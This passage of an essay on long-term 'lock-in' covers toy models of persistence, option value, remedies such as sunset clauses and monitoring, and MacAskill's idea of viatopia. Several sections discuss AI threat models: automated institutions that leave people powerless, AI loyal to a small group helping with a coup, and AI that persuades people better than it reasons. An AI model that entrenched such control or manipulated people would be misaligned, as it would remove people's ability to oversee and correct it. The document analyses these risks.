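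A lock-in that nobody maintains could last if people become less able to respond to it. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of leaving a bad path in the first generation, and this chance falls by a tenth with each generation as they forget how to manage without it. Added over all future generations, these chances come to a finite total of 1, so the population has about a 36 per cent chance of never leaving.

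This result depends on capacity falling all the way to zero. In the toy model of the town and its water company, capacity levels off at 0.1. If the town's yearly chance of escape were a tenth of its capacity, that chance would never fall below 1 per cent, and the town would almost certainly escape within 500 years.

### What a maintainer adds

The main argument against permanent lock-in by structure is that shocks and gradual drift should eventually end a lock-in that nobody is trying to maintain. A dictator can counter such changes, for example by replacing a disloyal general or banning a new religion.

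Keeping copies of a document shows how much difference maintenance can make. Suppose an archive keeps three copies of a law, and each has a 1 per cent chance of acquiring an error in any year. If a clerk compares them every year and corrects the odd one out, the chance that at least two copies acquire errors in the same year is only about 2 per cent over 69 years. Without the clerk, errors accumulate, and after 69 years there is a 50 per cent chance that at least two copies are wrong.

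Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could provide extremely good maintainers. An AI-run institution could store its goals in many places and use digital error correction to fix damage. When it faced a difficult decision, it could restart an AI system from its original version, which would be a little like asking a constitution's drafters what they meant. Systems that had learned less from the world could supervise those that had learned more and so might have drifted from their goals. For important decisions, many copies could review the evidence in different orders and then vote.

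In the example of the archive, each extra pair of copies makes an uncorrected error about thirty times less likely. An institution that kept adding copies could reduce this risk fast enough to last forever. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a good argument that persuades one AI system may persuade all its copies. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could prevent this by refusing to consider such arguments, even if that ended progress in philosophy. They think an institution could probably eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, but say they can't rule out every source.

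A maintainer can also be a weakness. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, explains that governments fall when enough of the people with military power coordinate a rebellion, which is why totalitarian governments try to stop people from talking to each other. A path that nobody controls has no government to overthrow. People may also repair the path for their own reasons, even though nobody is trying to preserve it. If a baker dies, for example, another may open a shop because there is money in selling bread. The objection about wear therefore applies only to paths that nobody has a reason to repair.

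### A market

Markets repair themselves. When a company fails, others take its customers, and none of them needs to care whether the market survives. This makes it very hard for people to get rid of buying and selling, but it doesn't preserve any particular product. VHS beat Beta, but DVDs had replaced VHS about thirty years after its launch. A market may therefore keep people locked in to an inferior technology only until somebody invents one good enough to attract users of both that technology and its rival. If invention stopped, people would no longer have this way out.

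A market can also destroy what it depends on. In the irrigated valley, the grain trade keeps farmers growing irrigated grain until salt ruins the soil, and then the trade ends because there is nothing to sell. People escape a lock-in when it ends only if they have something better to move to, so counting how often bad arrangements end would overestimate how often people recover.

### A convention

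Footbinding can show how long a convention might last if only chance could end it. With the earlier payoffs (3 for a marriage without footbinding and 2 for a marriage with it), a family does better by giving up the custom once more than two-fifths of the families it might marry into have done so.

Suppose each family has a 10 per cent chance of experimenting with natural feet in any year, independently of the others, and goes back to footbinding if too few others join in. In a village of ten families, at least five must experiment in the same year to end the custom. The chance of this is 0.16 per cent a year, so the custom would last about 600 years on average. In a village of a hundred families, at least 41 must experiment in the same year, and the chance is less than one in a trillion a year.

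Random drift can therefore break a small convention within centuries but may never break a large one. Large conventions usually end when something affects many people at once, as pledges and economic change did with foot-binding in China. A convention could last forever only if people were unable to arrange such a change and nothing from outside could cause one. Conventions don't usually take away people's ability to arrange a change, since parents who bound their daughters' feet could still talk to one another and make promises.

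### A system of automated institutions

Suppose AI systems run most companies and government offices, and people no longer have any influence over them. Each system maintains its own machines, replaces failed suppliers and protects its budget. None of them aims to keep people powerless, but together they repair almost everything that does. This arrangement would be able to recover from shocks as a dictator can, even though, like a market, it would have nobody in charge.

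Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives reasons to doubt that such systems would keep the same values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can be copied for ever too, but it changes and "consistently rots". Hanson thinks MacAskill confuses two ways values might stop changing. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world, which Hanson considers unlikely soon. In the other, competition in a stable environment eventually favours whichever values are fittest.

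His doubts about immortality apply mainly to the first way. Competition could keep people powerless even if every AI system drifted, as long as involving people remained a disadvantage. If giving people a say in decisions raises a company's costs by 5 per cent, a company that drifts into doing so loses customers, and its rivals take its place. If it has no effect on costs, competition won't reverse the drift, and people might regain some influence by chance. If it makes the company more efficient, competition will spread the practice.

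Hanson and Karnofsky disagreed about a similar point in the comments on Overcoming Bias. Hanson thought lock-in could plausibly come about only through a government over the whole civilisation or a large advantage for local defence. Karnofsky replied that a society might also lock in features that put it at little competitive disadvantage. Modern governments, for example, have differed widely in their ideology and respect for human rights while remaining close enough in wealth and strength to compete. Karnofsky's point seems right, but if a feature makes no difference to competition, competition won't restore it after a shock. People or institutions committed to keeping it would have to do that.

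Karnofsky divides possible long-run futures into three kinds. In the first, governments might lock in whatever they choose. In the second, societies might remain free and unpredictable. In the third, military competition continues but has a predictable result, perhaps a galaxy full of beings that do little except strive for resources. The third kind closely resembles what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, and it is the best candidate for a permanent lock-in that nobody maintains. The same competition that threatens any government that wants to stay the same would sustain this future.

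### Stability by default

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the world's values might also stabilise with little deliberate effort if four conditions held together: no major technologies were left to invent, people no longer died of old age, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and AI systems with different goals were equally good at gaining resources. New inventions and new generations would then no longer change people's values, and no set of values would spread by giving its holders an advantage. Finnveden and colleagues call this combination of conditions "not very unlikely".

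Something similar could happen with territory. MacAskill argues that the first groups to claim star systems could keep them indefinitely if the systems were much easier to defend than to attack. The result would depend on who was powerful or rich when settlement began, even if nobody had wanted to fix the distribution of power permanently.

In both cases, everyone maintains a part of the pattern without anyone maintaining the whole. Each person keeps their own values, or each group defends its own stars. A structural lock-in can therefore have millions of maintainers. It would be less secure than an institution built to resist change, because the owners could still change their minds, trade or give things away.

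### Lasting for centuries and lasting for ever

These cases suggest that lock-in by structure has to meet several conditions, and that each is much stricter if the lock-in is to be permanent:

| | To last for centuries | To last for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | People or machines usually restore the path after a shock | They never lose the ability or the incentive to do so |
| Outsiders | None intervenes effectively for a long time | None exists, or none can ever break in |
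| New technology | It doesn't make a better path easy to reach | Invention stops, or always favours the same path |
| Response capacity | It is too low for people to leave soon | It falls towards zero quickly enough and never recovers |

Many structures have met the conditions in the middle column. Footbinding lasted for centuries, and farming has lasted much longer. But no historical record is long enough to distinguish a path that will never end from one that has a small, constant chance of ending. If farming had faced a 1 per cent chance of ending in every century, it would still have had a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, but practically no chance of lasting a million.

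Nothing is likely to last for ever. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes, and a civilisation that nobody directs might not prepare to leave Earth. Finnveden and colleagues expect usable resources to run out eventually even in space. Hanson thinks whoever controls Earth's civilisation will face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. A lock-in that lasted until then would still cover almost all the future that people could hope to influence.

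The evidence that a structure could last even that long is weak. It depends on predictions about technology that doesn't exist yet and about how AI systems would compete over periods far longer than human history. Karnofsky, who considers lock-in a serious possibility, says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning about it.

But a bad path can take up most of the future without being permanent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Karnofsky adds that an open society may have many chances to become locked in, while a locked-in one may have few or no chances to become open again. Suppose that each century an open society has a 1 per cent chance of becoming locked in, and a locked-in society has a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping. Every lock-in ends, after a thousand centuries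 on average, but in the long run the society spends about 91 per cent of its time locked in.

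## The value and the cost of staying able to change course

A society can lower its risk of lock-in by delaying decisions that it couldn't reverse, but it goes without their benefits while it waits. In the 1970s, economists worked out when waiting is worthwhile. Their answer assumes that people who wait will still be able to act later, but a population may lose that ability.

### What waiting is worth

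Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land now can still develop it later. If the owner will know more by then about what the land is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even if the owner doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this *quasi-option value*. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion by studying plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

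Suppose the water company offers to buy the town's waterworks, and the sale would be final. The sale would bring the town 6 million over the first ten years. After that, it would bring another 10 million if the company is good at the job or cost the town 10 million if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. The town could instead lease the works to the company for ten years, earn 3 million, and see how well the company does. It could then sell the works if the company is good or take them back if it is bad.

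| | First ten years | Afterwards, if the company is good | Afterwards, if the company is bad | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 6 | +10 | −10 | 6 |
| Lease, then decide | 3 | +10 | 0 | 8 |

The lease is worth 3 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 8, compared with 6 for the sale, because the town will sell only if the news is good. A planner who averaged the later outcomes without accounting for that choice would count them as zero and prefer the sale, by 6 to 3.

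Economists measure this advantage in two ways. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) defines quasi-option value as what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. Here it is 5, because the lease is worth 8 if the town learns and only 3 if it doesn't. The town should wait because 5 is more than the 3 it gives up by not selling at once. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the same term for the net gain over the best immediate commitment, which is 8 − 6 = 2. Both measures favour the lease, but figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same measure.

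Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision has value only if people learn something by waiting, and that the information has value only if they are still free to act on it. The basic models take this freedom for granted. Suppose instead that the town has only a probability q of still being able to act on the news after ten years. Otherwise, its staff have forgotten how to run the works, and the company stays whether it is good or bad. The possible gain and loss then cancel out on average, so the lease is worth only the first 3 million. Its expected value is therefore

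q × 8 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 + 5q

This is more than 6 only if q is greater than 0.6. If q is 0.5, the lease is worth 5.5 and the town should sell. The lease leaves both choices legally open, but that is worth less when the town may be unable to act on them.

A town needs to be quite capable for q to reach 0.6. If it has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the four steps of noticing, devising, agreeing and acting, q is about 0.66 and leasing is slightly better than selling. At 85 per cent, q is about 0.52 and selling is better. Small improvements may also be worth nothing. For example, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 makes no difference because selling is still better. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increases the best available total from 6 million to 8 million, so the town could reasonably spend up to 2 million on that improvement.

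Waiting can reduce q. In the toy model of the town and its water company, leaving nearly everything to the company for six years pushed the town past the point of no return, and this lease lasts ten years. To stay able to change course, the town would have to keep running part of the waterworks itself during the lease, and it would then probably earn less than 3 million.

### When waiting isn't worth it

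Even where people can act later, quasi-option value may be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rica's forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them, but mattered considerably less than other questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, people valued waiting much more. To give up a year in which to learn more, they implicitly wanted compensation of over 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the improvements. The survey had only 158 respondents, though, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for a whole civilisation.

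Delay can also cause irreversible changes. People sometimes argue for postponing action on climate change until the science improves, since money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered. The OECD replies that warming continues in the meantime and may also be irreversible, so a fair comparison has to include both the spending and the warming. The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay often reduces the total benefit of an action and can leave it too late to work. Reversibility is also a matter of degree, because it depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it.

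Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. A town that leases its waterworks for ten years instead of selling never gets back the extra money it would have earned in that time from a sale. A rule against doing anything irreversible would therefore forbid waiting as well as acting. It is more useful to ask which losses would leave people unable to correct their next mistake.

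### Keeping people able to respond

*Independent monitoring* helps people notice problems. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official laboratory tests and reduce their emissions during them. Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. The study cost about 50,000 dollars, which was tiny compared with the harm. But nobody knew in advance which cars to test, so the cost of monitoring includes the checks that find nothing. The engineers succeeded partly because they tested the cars on the road, since a second laboratory repeating the official test would have got the same result as the regulators.

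*Diversity* gives people more responses to choose from. By 1970, most American maize carried a trait that stopped it producing pollen, so seed companies did not have to pay workers to remove the tassels by hand. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of fungus, which destroyed about 15 per cent of that year's national crop. Seed companies recovered within about two years because they still had older kinds of maize without the trait, but producing that seed meant paying for hand labour again. Keeping a variety of methods often costs money in this way, because somebody has to go on using or storing the ones that look inferior. A farmer who pays for this alone may lose money every year until the fungus arrives, so seed banks and other shared stores usually need public money or a common fund.

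*Practised manual skills* help people act when a system fails. In 2014, Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. The results suggested that pilots might retain these mental skills better if they actively followed what the automation was doing. A waterworks that made its staff turn valves by hand once a year could therefore be practising the wrong skill, if in a crisis they would need to judge which valve to turn. Practice also takes time from other work, and flying by hand on a real flight leaves a pilot with less attention for everything else.

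A *sunset clause* ends a law or institution on a fixed date unless people agree to renew it, so critics don't have to organise a repeal. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends such clauses for major new laws and institutions. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years" because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill also suggests measuring the term by the amount of computation done rather than in years, since a society full of fast AI systems could change a lot in a short time.

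His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements. Five years later, they began negotiating permanent ones, which took effect after another four years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But the members spent four years renegotiating, and one success doesn't show how such clauses usually perform.

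Renewal can become a formality. Parliament brought back British income tax as a temporary measure in 1842. The tax still expires every year, and Parliament always renews it. A sunset clause also doesn't protect anyone if people can't refuse to renew. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to lapse after four years. By then, parliament contained only Nazis and their chosen guests, and it extended the act.

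Bargaining power that doesn't depend on goodwill helps people act against the wishes of those in charge. In Switzerland, anyone who collects 50,000 signatures within 100 days can force a national vote on a new federal law. Voters have rejected roughly two in five of the laws challenged this way since 1874, so members of parliament have good reason to consult possible opponents before passing a law. This slows legislation, and people who already have the vote can use it against those who don't. In 1959, Swiss men voted by two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and women didn't gain that right until 1971.

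The Swiss system still relies on officials to obey the result, but control over something that others need can give leverage without that obedience. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make essential parts of the supply chain for advanced computer chips. Replacing their factories and machines would take years, so these countries could have considerable leverage over whoever leads in AI. He suggests that democratic countries other than the United States could strengthen this position by building more data centres and chip factories. This could intensify an international arms race, a drawback he acknowledges for many of his proposals. It would also give leverage to governments, which their citizens would still need some way to control.

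None of these measures is enough alone, because people need all four parts of response capacity. Money spent on the weakest part may therefore achieve much more than the same money spent on a strong one. For example, the town with the tasteless solvent in its well should pay for a water test before it practises repairing pumps.

### Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

How people can best keep or regain control also depends on why they are losing it. If an actor wants to lock in a path, people can remove that actor or limit what the actor can do. If the path would continue even with a well-meaning successor in that actor's place, people need to change the incentives, switch together, or rebuild an ability they have lost.

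MacAskill's proposals for preventing dictatorship with advanced AI belong mainly to the first kind, because each makes it harder for somebody to carry out a plan. He worries that one leader or a small group could gain control of AI systems loyal to them personally. He suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, having several branches of government oversee it, and restricting even senior executives' access to the most powerful systems.

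They would do much less about a race that nobody wants. MacAskill expects that most leaders would prefer to slow an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, because such upheaval would threaten their own positions. But the United States might fear that China would use a pause to catch up, and China might fear the same about the United States. A remedy has to make it safe for each side to hold back. MacAskill's example is a pledge by one country to build only a limited amount of new power generation each year. If it kept the pledge, the other could do the same, and either could resume building if its rival cheated. Power stations are easy to see, but a limit on software would be much harder to verify, and better software alone might speed up AI enormously.

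Restraint and treaties are not enough to restore a lost ability. The farmers who forgot how to farm without wells need seed, teachers, and enough food or money to get through the years when they are still bad at dry farming. The Polar Inuit relearned kayak-making from people who already knew how. A country that wanted to rebuild a skill after automating it would probably have to pay for beginners' slower, worse work until they became competent.

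Many cases need two remedies. When a water company's new owner triples the bills because nobody in town can replace the company, a price cap would give residents quick relief. Training local staff would take longer but would remove the owner's opportunity to exploit the residents. If the cap came first and everyone stopped worrying, the town might never do the training.

A remedy for one kind of lock-in can make the other more likely. One way to slow the intelligence explosion is to let a single country or project get so far ahead that it can pause without being overtaken. MacAskill warns that this carries a strong risk of creating an extremely powerful entity, and with it a risk of autocracy. He therefore prefers a leading country in which several companies share power, a coalition of democracies, or a project that includes the whole world. He also suggests speeding up AI development in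 democracies to stop autocracies from dominating, but that could make the race harder to slow. Anyone proposing a remedy should say which kind of lock-in they fear more and how their remedy affects the other.

### What ought to be hard to undo

Making everything as reversible as possible would be a mistake. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865. Under Jefferson's rule that laws expire after 19 years, it would have lapsed in 1884, after federal troops had stopped protecting Black citizens in the South and white supremacists had regained power there. People freed from slavery would have had to win their freedom again under much worse conditions. Rights and bans on atrocities exist partly to take some questions off the agenda, so that nobody's safety depends on winning the next vote.

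Openness can also allow people who intend to end it to gain power. The Weimar constitution allowed a two-thirds majority of parliament to change almost anything. The Nazis arrested or intimidated their opponents and used that procedure to pass the Enabling Act. West Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic principles of human dignity and democracy. A dictator might ignore the text, but he could not claim to be following it, which might make it easier for judges, soldiers and officials to refuse his orders.

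Another reason to bind ourselves is that people can't rely on a promise that is easy to withdraw. MacAskill suggests that China might accept American leadership in AI if the United States credibly promised to share power and benefits afterwards. He argues that this would be in America's interest too, since 80 per cent of an enormous pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of getting all of it. But if the next president could cancel the arrangement, China would have little reason to accept it. So agreements that could free countries from a race may have to be hard to leave.

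The same device can also protect an atrocity. The original American constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until then. Its drafters considered this a reasonable concession for union. People's confidence in a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether it deserves permanent protection.

It may be better to ask what would happen if the protected rule turned out to be wrong. If a permanent ban on torture somehow proved to be a mistake, people could still say so, look for other ways to achieve what they wanted, and live with the consequences. But if a permanent ban on criticising the government was a mistake, nobody would be allowed to say so. Rules that protect people's ability to notice mistakes, argue and organise are therefore the strongest candidates for being hard to undo. The case for entrenching answers to questions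 we barely understand is weaker. MacAskill's examples of such questions are what rights AI systems should have and how to divide the resources of space, and he recommends temporary commitments for both. However, even a temporary decision about space might be hard to reverse once settlers had left.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's idea of *viatopia* combines some openness with some permanence. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a stage from which a society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. MacAskill compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. It differs from *utopianism*, which means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, and from *protopianism*, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks past utopias are a warning against utopianism.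 He thinks protopianism would give too little guidance if superintelligent AI created many huge problems at once, because people would have to decide which to solve first.

One reason to stay able to change course is humility. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book, Stein summarises MacAskill's view that later generations will probably have more insight than we do, so we shouldn't impose our values on them. Another reason is how much better the future could be. In his essays on better futures, MacAskill, of Forethought, supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that a future in which it survives would be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would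 add 80 per cent of 90 per cent, or 72 per cent. The calculation compares complete solutions to both problems. Whether anyone can make progress on the second is uncertain, and MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his approach.

His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People would also need to be able to reflect on their values and to debate in ways that let better arguments win over time. The list includes both keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making these arrangements hard to overturn. A society could do both by keeping the way people make decisions stable while letting the decisions themselves change, but it would still have to rule out some futures, such as those in which a majority abolishes the debate.

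A society could create all of this in steps. Forethought describes how a leading country might pause frontier AI development for a month, then decide near the end whether it needs another. A global convention might write a constitution that lasts only a year, then use the year to negotiate a better one. Each step is more feasible than a pause of several decades because it is smaller, and people would know more each time they decided whether to continue. However, a government might end the pause after the first month because its rivals were catching up, and a temporary constitution might give its first officeholders time to make their positions permanent.

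The cryptographer Wei Dai, who has long written about philosophical problems in AI, objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. A society can't arrange for better arguments to win without an agreed way to recognise them. He also thinks that the vast majority of people lack either the mental capacity or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that they often adopt moral views to gain status. He doubts that this can be solved without a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept.

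His claim about most people's abilities is stronger than the evidence he gives for it, but the problem of recognising better arguments doesn't depend on it. That problem is most serious for reaching a near-best future, which requires people to find out what is best. A society could avoid wars, keep catastrophic risks low and repair obvious mistakes without settling that question. So viatopia may be more achievable as a way to avoid bad lock-in than as a route to the best possible future.

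The two also disagree about when to pause AI development. MacAskill favours a pause around when AI reaches human level, because decision-makers could then use much better AI advice. Wei Dai wants a pause now as well, partly because it could set a precedent and make later pauses easier. He fears that AI systems might become better at persuading people than at making progress in philosophy. If so, the advice people had waited for could make them less able to judge what to do next. Whether the later pause is worth waiting for depends on both how much the AI advisers know and whether people could still recognise and reject bad advice.
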